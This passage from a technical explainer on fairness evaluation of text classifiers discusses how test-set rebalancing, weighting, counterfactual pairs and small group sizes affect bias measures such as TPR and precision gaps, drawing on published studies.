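Developers also subsample and oversample training data, which produces a different classifier. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) did both with the occupation biographies in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. The correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.76 to 0.32 when they subsampled the training data, but only to 0.73 when they oversampled it. The classifier itself improved in that experiment, whereas rebalancing a test set can shrink the gap without changing the classifier.

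### Subsampling

Subsampling deletes examples of the larger group at random until the two groups are the same size. For the biographies, the tester does this separately within each occupation. If the rarer gender makes up a share m of an occupation's biographies, subsampling keeps a share 2m of the occupation's total. Oversampling instead repeats the rarer gender's biographies until the groups are equal, so each one appears (1 − m)/m times on average. The table applies both formulas to the gender shares that Orgad and Belinkov list.

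| Occupation | Rarer gender | Biographies that survive subsampling | Copies of each rarer-gender biography in oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | Men, 7.16% | 14.3% | 13.0 |
| Rapper | Women, 9.69% | 19.4% | 9.3 |
| Surgeon | Women, 14.82% | 29.6% | 5.7 |
| Teacher | Men, 39.76% | 79.5% | 1.5 |
| Journalist | Women, 49.51% | 99.0% | 1.0 |

Deleting most of the female dietitians to balance a test set makes the TPR gap only moderately more uncertain, because most of the uncertainty already comes from the small number of men. Suppose a test set has 50 male and 650 female dietitians, and the classifier correctly identifies 80 percent of each group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the TPR gap is about ±11.5 percentage points. If the tester deletes 600 of the women, or 86 percent of all the dietitians, the interval widens to about ±15.7 points.

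A subsampled result also depends on which women's biographies are kept, so two testers who draw different samples from the same set will get different gaps. To address this, testers can repeat the draw many times and report the average and the spread, as Borkan and colleagues did when they deleted template sentences. If the gap changes sign from one draw to the next, a tester can learn very little from a single draw.

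Subsampling does not change any difference in difficulty. It does change the mix of occupations, since it removes most dietitians and keeps nearly all journalists. Dietitians become rarer among the women, which tends to lower precision for women. They become more common among the men, because every male dietitian stays while many male surgeons and software engineers are removed, and this tends to raise precision for men. A tester who wants to keep the original mix of occupations has to weight the remaining biographies.

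### Oversampling

Oversampling keeps all the women and repeats each male dietitian about 13 times. The copies add no information, but ordinary statistical software treats each one as a new person. With 50 male dietitians and a TPR of 80 percent, the 95 percent interval for the men's TPR is about ±11 points, but software that counts 650 men would report about ±3 points. A gap could then appear statistically significant even though the data include only 50 men.

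The bootstrap avoids this error if the tester resamples before rebalancing. The tester draws people at random from the original test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then copies entries for the rarer gender and calculates the gap. Repeating this about a thousand times shows how much the gap varies with the choice of people.

Copying also multiplies mistakes in the test set. If one of the male dietitians is really a chef with the wrong gold label, the error counts 13 times.

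TPR is a simple check on the procedure. Repeating everyone in a cell equally often cannot change the share that the classifier gets right, so each gender's TPR should stay the same apart from rounding. In the balancing experiment by Orgad and Belinkov, the TPR gaps hardly changed. A large change would suggest a programming error, or copies drawn at random from very few people.

### Where the two balanced sets disagree

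Balancing also changed three other scores in that experiment, besides reversing the precision correlation. Each of the three compares a distribution for women and one for men with the distribution for everyone.

| Score | What should be distributed alike for women and men | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Predicted occupations, among all people | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
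| Separation | Predicted occupations, among people with the same true occupation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | True occupations, among people with the same predicted occupation | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

Orgad and Belinkov say they measured the differences by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where P is one gender's distribution, Q is the distribution for everyone, and the sum runs over the occupations. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The score adds up the divergences, so a higher score means more bias. All six values on the balanced sets differ significantly from the original ones. By separation, both forms of balancing make the classifier look much fairer. By sufficiency, oversampling makes it look fairer and subsampling makes it look nearly five times as biased.

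Orgad and Belinkov explain the reversal in precision but not these changes. The fall in independence is expected, because even a perfect classifier would show a gap on the original set but not on a balanced one. The same is true of the measure that Kher and colleagues used.

Separation falls partly because the score compares each gender's results with the results for everyone, which depend on the mix of men and women. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women in an occupation, and the score counts only whether each answer is right or wrong. If a tenth of the people are women, the classifier is right about 88 percent of everyone, and the two genders' divergences from the overall result add up to 0.117. If half are women, the overall figure is 80 percent and the divergences add up to 0.065. The score nearly halves even though the classifier treats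 each gender exactly as before. This effect is too small to explain a fall from 2.27 to 0.23. When the test set is balanced with exact copies of existing examples, it lowers the score by at most a factor of about 2.6, even for dietitians, the occupation with the most uneven split.

#### The jump in sufficiency

The sufficiency score of 9.15 is stranger. On a balanced set, gender does not predict occupation, so a classifier with a separation score of 0 would also have a sufficiency score of 0. More generally, if each divergence were weighted by the number of people behind it, sufficiency could not exceed separation on such a set. The published scores weight every occupation equally, however few people the classifier assigned to it. A sufficiency of 9.15 beside a separation of 0.35 must therefore come mainly from small groups, such as the handful of men whom the classifier labels as dietitians,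 unless the two scores use different distances.

Small groups raise the score by chance. When n people fall into K categories, the average divergence between their observed distribution and the true one is roughly (K − 1)/(2n). With five categories, that is 0.005 for 400 people but 0.2 for ten, even if nothing is wrong with the classifier. Subsampling cuts the number of women in a mostly female occupation to match the number of men, so the estimates for both groups become noisy.

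An empty cell is worse because the divergence is then undefined. AllenNLP's *fairness metrics*, the documentation for software that Orgad and colleagues used, warns that the result is "NaN" (not a number) if the classifier never predicts an occupation for one of the groups. It recommends the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Orgad and colleagues had this problem in their study, which also used subsampled test sets, and switched to the Wasserstein distance for sufficiency only.

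The average sufficiency score over ten training runs was 9.45, so the later 9.15 was probably not due to one unlucky run. Both scores are consistent with the sparse-cell explanation, since every run used a subsampled test set. But sparse cells are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the oversampled set contains the same few male dietitians, copied 13 times, and its score is only 0.74.

Another possible explanation is that the later paper's subsampled score is a Wasserstein distance, like the earlier one. The later paper mentions only the KL divergence, but 9.45 and 9.15 are similar. If the 1.94 and 0.74 are KL divergences, the three numbers are not all on the same scale and the jump is meaningless. A Wasserstein distance would be hard to interpret in any case, because it requires a distance between every pair of occupations. If those distances came from numbering the occupations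 1 to 28, confusing the first with the last would count 27 times as much as confusing the first with the second.

A tester could settle the matter by computing all three values with the same distance measure and then shuffling the genders within each occupation. Any score that remains after shuffling is due to chance.

Some of the difference between the balanced sets may be real. Subsampling makes dietitians rarer and oversampling nearly doubles them, so the ratio of dietitians to journalists is almost 13 times as high in the oversampled set as in the subsampled one. Precision gaps are usually wider for rare classes, as they were for the invented nurse classifier. That could be why the average precision gap was larger on the subsampled set.

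The choice of method does not always matter much. *MultiFair* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, balanced its data both ways and found similar AUC values, though subsampling, which it calls downsampling, gave slightly lower ones. This is weak evidence about precision or sufficiency, because AUC does not depend directly on base rates. The study also rebalanced its training data, so it did not test one fixed classifier on two test sets.

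Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets for measuring bias but do not choose between the two ways of making one. Anyone who follows their advice should report which method they used and the number of different people in the smallest cells.

### Weighting

A tester can also use every example once but give some more weight than others, which statisticians call standardisation. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014), the actuary Neison used it in 1844 to object to a comparison of English districts by average age at death. Because the districts' populations differed in age, he recalculated each average as if the district had London's age distribution.

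The tester first divides the examples into strata, such as easy and hard items, and scores each group within each stratum. The standardised score for a group is

Σ sᵢ × αᵢ

where αᵢ is the group's score in stratum i and sᵢ is the weight of that stratum, which is the same for both groups. The weights add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the system was right about 95 percent of easy items and 60 percent of hard ones for everyone, but men came out 14 points ahead because more of their items were easy. If easy items get a weight of 60 percent, both groups score

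0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% = 81%

and the gap disappears. In the variant where the system was right about 96 and 62 percent of the women's items, the women's standardised score is 82.4 percent. They are now 1.4 points ahead of the men instead of 12.4 points behind.

Weighting can also equalise base rates. Giving each male dietitian a weight of 13 has the same effect on the scores as including him 13 times, and weights need not be whole numbers. For a classifier with two classes, the tester can use the precision formula to calculate each group's precision at any common base rate from its TPR and FPR, without weighting individual examples.

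#### Choosing the weights

The weights affect the overall gap whenever the gap differs between strata. Suppose a system scores five points higher for women than for men on easy items and five points lower on hard ones. Overall, it scores one point higher for women if easy items get 60 percent of the weight, and one point lower if they get 40 percent. Neither result is more correct, so the tester should publish the gap in each stratum along with the weighted average, and choose weights that match the texts the system will receive.

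Both groups also need examples in every stratum. If the men's half of the test set has no hard items, there is no score for men on hard items to weight. Very small strata are almost as bad. With two hard items from men, the men's standardised accuracy would be 57, 77 or 97 percent, depending on whether the system got neither, one or both right. A tester can spot this problem by listing the number of examples in each stratum and checking how much the result changes when the most heavily weighted examples are removed.

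#### Choosing the strata

Weighting removes only differences in the variables used to define the strata. Keiding and Clayton retell a warning from 1882 by the Danish statistician Westergaard, who asked whether doctors in Denmark died earlier than other men. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the doctors in his data died. He compared this with the number of deaths expected if doctors had died at the same rate as other men of their age.

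| Where the doctors lived | Deaths | Expected from national rates | Expected from local rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 108 | 98 | 156 |
| Provincial towns | 159 | 143 | 183 |
| Rural districts | 74 | 60 | 53 |
| Total | 341 | 301 | 392 |

Doctors' deaths were 13 percent above the number expected from national rates, but 13 percent below the number expected from local rates. Both calculations allow for age, but only the second allows for the high death rates in Copenhagen, where a third of the doctors' years in the data were spent. Even the second total doesn't show that rural doctors died considerably more often than their neighbours.

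Westergaard advised dividing the data further until another division no longer changed the result. This test is also useful for language data. If the gap stays the same after the tester splits the biographies by length, and again by source, then neither length nor source caused it. But each split leaves fewer examples in each stratum, so a small test set may run out of examples before the result stops changing.

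Extra strata can also do harm. *A General formulation for standardization of rates* (2008) warns that the usual adjustment of cancer rates for age can introduce a distortion. In a language test, the worst mistake would be to define "hard" as whatever the system gets wrong, because every group would then score 100 percent on easy items and 0 percent on hard ones, and the standardised gap would be zero however biased the system was. People who have not seen the system's answers should decide which items are hard. They also have to decide which differences between the groups should be corrected for. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a causal model to make that choice.

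### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs need no strata because every text about a woman has a version about a man. The groups therefore match in size, base rates and, if the rewriting is good, difficulty. Czarnowska and colleagues also allow several versions for each group, such as Anna, Mary and Liz for women and Adam, Mark and Chris for men, so the result depends less on any one name.

#### Unnatural sentences

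Simple word swaps often make a text incoherent. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) gives the example "He and his friends are too jovial". A program that changes only one word might produce "She and his friends", where "she" and "his" refer to different people. If a system performs worse on the second version, the mismatched pronouns may be the reason.

In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used a large language model for the rewriting, because human rewriting is slow and expensive and word lists miss indirect references. They gave the model real online comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". It produced up to 16 versions of each comment, and a program discarded those that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention the group. People then checked whether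 each remaining version was fluent, still referred to the group, and deserved the same toxicity label as the original. They also rated how close the two were in meaning.

The results read better than simple swaps, but the two texts in a pair may differ in more than the group. In one pair, the model turned a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes, and also added a missing "a". If a toxicity filter scored the two versions differently, the cause could be religion, gender or grammar. In another pair, the model changed "born transgender" to "born left-handed", which is fluent but changes the subject of the debate. A tester should read a sample of the pairs and list every difference before attributing a gap to the group.

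#### Clues left behind

A swap can also change too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that biographies without names and pronouns still reveal gender, and Orgad and colleagues later found such clues even among people with the same job. Among nurses, for example, the word "midwife" pointed to women and "emergency" to men.

If a tester changes "she" to "he" in the biography of a nurse who trained as a midwife, the midwifery training still suggests a woman. Comparing the two versions measures the classifier's response to the pronoun, but the gap may be smaller than the one between real women and men. To check for such clues, the tester can train a program to predict the original gender from the swapped texts. The closer its accuracy is to chance, the fewer clues remain.

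#### Changes that would matter for anyone

Some models change their answers after almost any edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested this with medical questions, first by swapping the patient's gender and then by rephrasing one sentence without changing its meaning. In one example, the model changed its answer both times. The researchers also repeated an earlier study that found racial disparities in language models' recommendations for treating pain. The repeat found five significant demographic effects, and harmless changes produced a matching significant effect for four of them.

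The apparent racial bias may therefore have been largely a general sensitivity to wording. But the two effects could still differ in size, so a tester should compare them directly instead of checking whether each is significant. Paraphrasing each text is an easy control, like replacing one man's name with another's.

#### Texts and groups that cannot be swapped

Some texts have no sensible counterpart for the other gender. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of how language models judge the urgency of emergency patients, swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 case descriptions and kept the symptoms and medical history the same. It excluded another 22 from the comparison because they had no counterfactual. So few exclusions can hardly affect an average, but exclusions could be a serious problem in other test sets. A complication of pregnancy, for example, cannot be given to a man, and a system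 that handled such cases badly would fail only women. Testers should therefore count the texts they leave out and score them separately.

For some groups, swapping words from a list is not enough. Speakers of a dialect differ from other speakers in grammar, vocabulary and spelling, often all in the same sentence. Word swaps such as "dis" for "this", which Liu and colleagues used, leave out most of these differences. People who speak both varieties could produce better pairs by writing the same message in each. The two versions could still differ in tone or detail, so other speakers would have to check that they mean the same thing. In speech recognition, having everyone read the same words solves the problem for accents, but it removes the differences in grammar that a dialect test needs.

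### Collecting more examples

Only new examples provide more information about how a system treats real people in a rare group, but collecting them takes a lot of work. If 7.16 percent of dietitians are men, finding another 100 male dietitians means going through about 1,400 dietitians' biographies.

Automatic labelling lowers the cost, but its errors distort results most for small groups. Suppose a program assigns the wrong gender to 1 percent of dietitians. About 12 percent of the people it labels as male dietitians are women, because far more dietitians are women than men. If the classifier does better on female dietitians, these errors make the measured TPR for men too high and the gap too small. People should therefore check all the rare group's labels by hand, even if they check only a sample of the others.

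Adding rare cases from a source where they are easy to find can equalize the numbers of women and men but introduce a new difference in difficulty. For instance, a tester might take male dietitians from the websites of professional sports clubs. Their biographies would mention athletes and training more often than those of dietitians in hospitals, and the classifier might mistake them for personal trainers. The tester can detect this by scoring the original and added men separately. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the tester should collect women from the same websites too, or weight the results by source.

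## Small groups and gaps that arise by chance

A tester collecting more biographies of male dietitians needs to know how many are enough. Even a system that treats two groups alike will usually score a little differently on them, because a test set contains only some of the texts the system could have received. These chance differences tend to be larger when there are fewer texts.

### How many examples a gap needs

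Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80 percent of nurses in the long run. In a test set with n nurses, the measured TPR varies around the true value p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 nurses this is 0.04, or four percentage points. If two groups consist of different people, their squared standard errors add up, so the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

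When both TPRs are 0.8 and each group has n nurses, this simplifies to √(0.32/n). A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For an interval of ±5 points, the tester solves

1.96 × √(0.32/n) = 0.05

which gives n = 0.32 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 490 nurses in each group. Only real nurses count towards this number.

That is too few to detect a 5-point gap reliably. If the true gap is exactly five points, the measured gap will be below five about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. For an 80 percent chance of excluding zero, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80 percent of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The equation becomes

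(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.32/n) = 0.05

and n rises to about 1,000 in each group. The table applies the same formulas to other sizes.

| Positives in each group | 95% interval for the gap | Chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±15.7 points | 10% |
| 100 | ±11.1 | 14% |
| 200 | ±7.8 | 24% |
| 490 | ±5.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | ±3.5 | 80% |
| 2,000 | ±2.5 | 98% |

With only 100 male nurses, the interval can't shrink below ±7.8 points, however many women the test set contains. The formulas also assume that the texts are independent. A thousand posts by 50 people carry less information than a thousand posts by a thousand people. The speech recognition test had the same problem, with only 40 speakers.

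Some published estimates are much higher. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated that a tester would need 11,903 sentences to conclude with 95 percent confidence that a pronoun resolution system is biased if it is 5 points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on others. That is 3.8 times as many sentences as WinoBias has. With WinoBias, the measured gap would have to be at least 9.75 points to support the same conclusion. Ethayarajh concluded that the test sets of the time could establish only the most egregious biases.

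The estimate is high partly because it uses Bernstein's inequality, which gives a guaranteed bound, whereas the standard error gives an approximation. But it is high mainly because it assumes the greatest possible variance. With equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, the variance is that high only if the system gets every sentence wrong, and then there can be no gap. For a system that gets a fifth of the sentences wrong, Bernstein's inequality requires about 2,450 sentences, and the standard error about 980. WinoBias is large enough by either calculation, as long as the tester does not divide it into smaller parts.

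### Surgeons in samples of different sizes

Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, measured how much gaps vary in practice. They drew 50 samples from the occupation biographies at each of four sizes: 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000. Every sample kept the original share of women and men in each occupation. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 70 percent of each sample and tested it on the rest, which produced 200 models.

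In the smaller samples, most TPR gaps for surgeons disadvantaged women, but some disadvantaged men. A company with only one such sample could have reached either conclusion. A sample of 10,000 biographies contained 51 female surgeons, only about 15 of whom were in the test set, so the classification of one woman could change the women's TPR by nearly seven points. The models labelled 41 people in these test sets as surgeons, 30 of them correctly. About one in 194 biographies is of a female surgeon, so a tester who wanted 490 of them would need about 95,000 biographies for testing alone.

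When Jourdan and colleagues compared how much the gaps varied, they had to leave out 15 of the 28 occupations, including dietitian, software engineer and attorney, because the model had assigned no women or no men to each of them in at least one sample.

The study's training sets grew along with its test sets, so it does not isolate the effect of a small test set. The largest test sets were 12 times the size of the smallest, but the number of predicted surgeons rose 22-fold, from 41 to 903. The classifiers had therefore changed, and some of the instability in the small samples probably came from training on only 7,000 biographies. A tester could separate the effects of training size and test size by training one model and scoring it on many small test sets.

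The paper's advice about measures also needs care. The gap in positive decisions, here the difference between the shares of women and men whom the model labels as surgeons, varied least, by about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the TPR gap and 0.2 for the precision gap. (The paper calls these figures variances, but they make sense only as standard deviations, and one sentence mislabels the TPR gap.) Jourdan and colleagues recommend the gap in positive decisions for small samples, arguing that it uses all 41 predicted surgeons while the other two use only the 30 correct ones.

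Losing 11 of 41 examples would increase a standard error by about 17 percent, not tenfold. A better explanation is that the way this gap is calculated keeps it small. If half of the 3,000 people in a test set are men and all 41 predicted surgeons are among them, the gap is only 2.7 points, so a spread of one point is relatively large. A perfect classifier would also show such a gap on these biographies. The paper warns that stability is no substitute for choosing a measure that fits the purpose.

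### Why summary measures come out too large

If a system treats women and men alike, chance is as likely to push the women's score minus the men's above zero as below it, so this gap averages zero over many tests. But a summary gap measure that subtracts the lowest group score from the highest can never be negative, so chance makes it too large on average.

If ten groups each have a true TPR of 0.8 and 100 positives, each measured TPR has a standard error of four points. The largest and smallest of ten random draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the expected summary gap is 3.08 × 4, or about 12 points, even though the system treats all ten groups alike. The gap will exceed 18 points in one test in twenty.

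| Number of groups | Average largest minus smallest, 100 positives each | With 1,000 positives each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 18.0 | 5.7 |

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six summary measures, including the largest score divided by the smallest and the average distance from the mean. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A tester who compared 15 age groups and then 40 languages could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across languages than across age groups, even if the true differences were the same size. The developer might then retrain the model to close a gap that does not exist, making it less accurate for everyone.

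#### Subtracting the noise

For one of the six measures, the variance of the groups' scores, the size of the error is known. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

so the correction is

corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) × Σ SEₖ²

where K is the number of groups and SEₖ is the standard error for group k. Suppose the TPRs of ten groups have an observed variance of 0.0036, a standard deviation of 6 points. With 100 positives each and TPRs near 0.8, the average squared standard error is about 0.0016. The corrected variance is 0.0020, and the standard deviation falls to 4.5 points. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero. The method dates from 1954, when the statistician William Cochran introduced it, and researchers later used it to estimate how much results differ between studies.

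The correction depends on a good estimate of each standard error. If a group has three positives and the system finds all of them, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. With a true TPR of 0.8, the system finds all three 51 percent of the time. Replacing n with n − 1 in the formula makes the squared standard error right on average, but a group of three still provides almost no information.

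#### Why a simple bootstrap fails

The bootstrap, which resamples the people in the test set, works for the gap between two named groups because the extra noise widens the range of results without shifting its centre. For a measure of spread, this noise also shifts the centre.

In the example with ten equal groups, the measured TPRs differ only by chance, with a variance of about 0.0016. A bootstrap sample starts from these measured values and adds its own noise of about the same size, which brings the variance to 0.0032. Subtracting 0.0016 once leaves 0.0016, although the true variance is zero. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each bootstrap result, the average over the groups of

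2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n²

where Y is a group's score in the bootstrap sample and n is the number of examples behind it.

They checked this with 1,000 simulated tests of 100 groups each. The true scores were either all 0.8 or ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often a 95 percent bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

| True scores | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
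|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Different | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Without the double correction, none of the intervals for a perfectly even-handed system included the right answer.

The choice also mattered on the census income data, where the uncorrected intervals suggested that a classifier's TPR differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the intervals with the double correction included zero. This does not establish that the TPRs were equal. People aged 86 to 95, for example, made up 0.1 percent of the test set, or about 15 people, and TPR is calculated from only the high earners among them.

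### What small numbers do to the scores themselves

A score from a small group can take only a few values. With three positives, the TPR is 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so it can never equal a true value of 80 percent. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) found in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that the distribution of scores also changes in jumps as a group grows. Suppose the true TPR is 80 percent and an auditor flags any group that scores below 75 percent. With seven positives, the auditor will wrongly flag the group 42 percent of the time. With eight, this drops to 20 percent, because six out of eight is exactly 75 percent and passes.

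Some scores may not exist at all. If 5 percent of people are nurses, a group of 20 has a 36 percent chance of containing none, and its TPR is then undefined. The choice of formula can make this worse. With five examples, there are 56 possible tables of true and false positives and negatives. TPR is undefined in six of them, and F1 in 21 if the tester calculates it from precision and recall. The equivalent formula

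F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

is undefined in only one. In the other 20, the system made at least one error and found no true positives, so F1 should be 0. Software that drops undefined values would discard exactly these failures and make the system look better for small groups.

Small groups inflate other measures for the same reason they inflate the summary measures. Calibration error is the difference between the predicted probability of an outcome and how often it occurs. If a toxicity filter gives a score of 0.8 to comments that are toxic 80 percent of the time, its true calibration error is zero. But in a sample of ten such comments, the share of toxic ones will differ from 80 percent by 9.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1 point in a sample of 1,000. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) warn in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that comparing calibration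 error between groups of different sizes may therefore show a gap where there is none. They propose a version of the measure that depends less on sample size.

#### Comparing a small group with a large one

Briscoe and colleagues propose a test, called MATCH, for whether a small group's score is unusual. The tester takes the rate from a large reference group and calculates how scores would vary by chance in a group of the smaller size at that rate. In the paper's example, the reference accuracy is 75 percent and a group of 100 scores 80. At the reference rate, the expected score is 75, with a standard deviation of 4.33. A score of 80 is higher than about 90 percent of the expected results, which is well within what chance can produce.

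A much larger gap can be inconclusive in a smaller group. If the reference accuracy is 80 percent and the system is right about 12 of 20 people, the gap is 20 points. If the system's true accuracy for the group were also 80 percent, the probability of 12 or fewer correct answers would be 3.2 percent, just above the 2.5 percent cutoff in each direction for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. For TPR, the calculation must also account for the number of positives, which varies from sample to sample.

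The test treats the reference rate as exact, so the reference group has to be much larger than the other one. If both groups have 100 people, the test leaves out half of the variance in the gap, and its false alarm rate rises from 5 percent to about 17 percent. Briscoe and colleagues list the uncertainty in the reference rate as future work.

They also suggest stabilising a small group's scores by adding a few imaginary examples, typically 5 to 20, in the same proportions as the reference group's results. In their experiments on data about criminal defendants and incomes, this brought the scores closer to those of the full group for every measure they tested.

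The method has a serious drawback for measuring bias, because it pulls the group's score towards the reference group's. Suppose a group of 20 has ten positives and the system finds five, a TPR of 50 percent. In the reference group, half the people are positives and the TPR is 80 percent. Adding 20 imaginary examples that match the reference group's rates adds eight found positives and two missed ones, so the TPR becomes 13/20, or 65 percent, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. This estimate may well be closer to the truth on average, but a tester who publishes it should also publish the raw counts.

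### Groups defined by several attributes

Testers also compare groups that combine several attributes, such as Black women, and these groups shrink quickly as testers add attributes. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count three attributes with two values each, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which combine into 2,592 groups. A test set of 100,000 people spread evenly over these groups would have about 39 people in each, and perhaps ten of those would count towards a TPR.

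*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) had this problem. It tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes. In one question, a Black man and a White woman approach someone, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. The right answer is "unknown" unless the model is given more information, which a second version of the question provides. Some questions combine race with gender, and others combine race with social class.

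One of their measures, differential fairness, is based on the largest ratio between two groups' rates of the same outcome. It is the smallest ε for which

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group 1) / P(outcome | group 2) ≤ e^ε

holds for every pair of groups. A value of 0 means equal rates. The outcome of interest was a "favourable" one, an answer that goes against the stereotype. If one group never receives a favourable answer and another receives at least one, the ratio involves a division by zero and ε has no upper limit.

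This happened in 13 of the 24 combinations of model, question set and version. On the 2,616 questions about race and gender without enough information, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both had accuracies that round to 1.00. Claude always answered "unknown", so every group had a rate of zero and Claude's score was a perfect 0. GPT-4o named a person in at most 13 of its answers, but its score was unbounded. A single answer can therefore change the score from the best possible to the worst. Adding a small number to every count would avoid the division by zero, but the result would depend on the number chosen. If one group has no favourable answers in 100 and another has one, adding 1 to each count gives a ratio of about 2, while adding 0.1 gives a ratio of about 11.

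For race and gender, five of the six models also had unbounded scores when the question included enough information, although most of their answers named a person. The mix of questions probably explains this. Each model's overall accuracy was within about a point of its accuracy on questions where the right answer fits the stereotype, so nearly all the questions must have been of that kind. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore rarely have given a "favourable" answer.

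The study's other group measure has the opposite weakness. It is the largest value, over all groups, of

|P(favourable) − P(favourable | group)| × P(group)

where P(group) is the group's share of the data. With many small groups, every product is small, and the measure never exceeded 0.03 for any model. For Llama 3, on race and gender questions with enough information, it was 0.02. Differential fairness for the same answers was 2.37, which means that the outcome was about 11 times as likely for one group as for another. Boufaied and colleagues describe the values near zero as low disparity, but the weighting alone could have kept them there.

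Himmelreich and colleagues object to this weighting on moral grounds, because it lowers the standard for small groups. If the tester tolerates a value of 0.01, a group with less than 1 percent of the data can never exceed that limit, even if the system is wrong about everyone in the group and right about everyone else. The weighting also discourages data collection. A 70-point gap for a group with a 1 percent share gives a value of 0.007. If the tester collects more examples from the group until its share is 20 percent, the same gap gives 0.14.

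### Reporting an uncertain gap

A tester should publish a confidence interval and the number of examples for every group. Petersen and colleagues prefer separate intervals to differences or ratios, because someone who knows the field can then judge which differences matter. Readers often check whether two intervals overlap, but that test is too strict. With 100 positives in each group and TPRs near 0.8, the intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of about 16 points, though a gap of 11 is statistically significant. The tester should therefore also publish an interval for the size of each important gap.

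The standard error formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a system finds ten out of ten positives, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 100 percent. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 72 to 100 percent.

Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. A threshold of 0.5 percent for each test brings the overall chance back to about 5 percent, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. Testers can limit this problem by choosing the few most important comparisons in advance, since fewer tests allow a less strict threshold.

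#### Using pairs

Counterfactual pairs need far fewer texts, because differences in difficulty between texts cancel out. The standard error of a paired gap is

√((d − g²)/n)

where n is the number of pairs, g is the gap and d is the share of pairs in which the system is right about only one of the two versions. If d is 6 percent, about 90 pairs give an interval of ±5 points, compared with 490 separate texts for each group. About 180 pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

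The same formula works for decisions without gold labels. In the hiring experiment by Gao, Jiang and Yan, GPT-3.5-turbo decided differently for the man and the woman in 2,577 of 48,048 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the model's 1.92-point gap would be ±0.21 points.

#### When the answer is "cannot tell"

Some groups are too small to show a gap, however badly a system treats them. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit for the gap in positive decisions. If a system rejects 90 percent of all applicants, it has a 35 percent chance of rejecting all ten members of a group by chance alone. The probability of rejecting every member falls to 2.5 percent only when the group has about 35 members. At an overall rejection rate of 30 percent, six rejections in a group of ten are enough to show a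 gap.

An auditor who flags every gap above a fixed size does not account for the size of the group. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split a set of criminal defendants' records into training and test sets 20 times. For one small group, a 10-point threshold indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while a test that allowed for the group's size never did. For a large group in a census dataset, the threshold missed a gap that the test detected.

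But a gap can be unfair even if it is not statistically significant. To check for this, a tester can choose the largest tolerable gap in advance and compare the whole interval with it. The table assumes a limit of five percentage points and TPRs near 0.8.

| Measured gap | Positives in each group | 95% interval | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100 | −9 to +13 | Cannot tell |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 0 to +4 | No gap above the limit |
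| 12 points | 100 | +1 to +23 | A gap, but it may be within the limit |
| 12 points | 1,000 | +8 to +16 | A gap above the limit |

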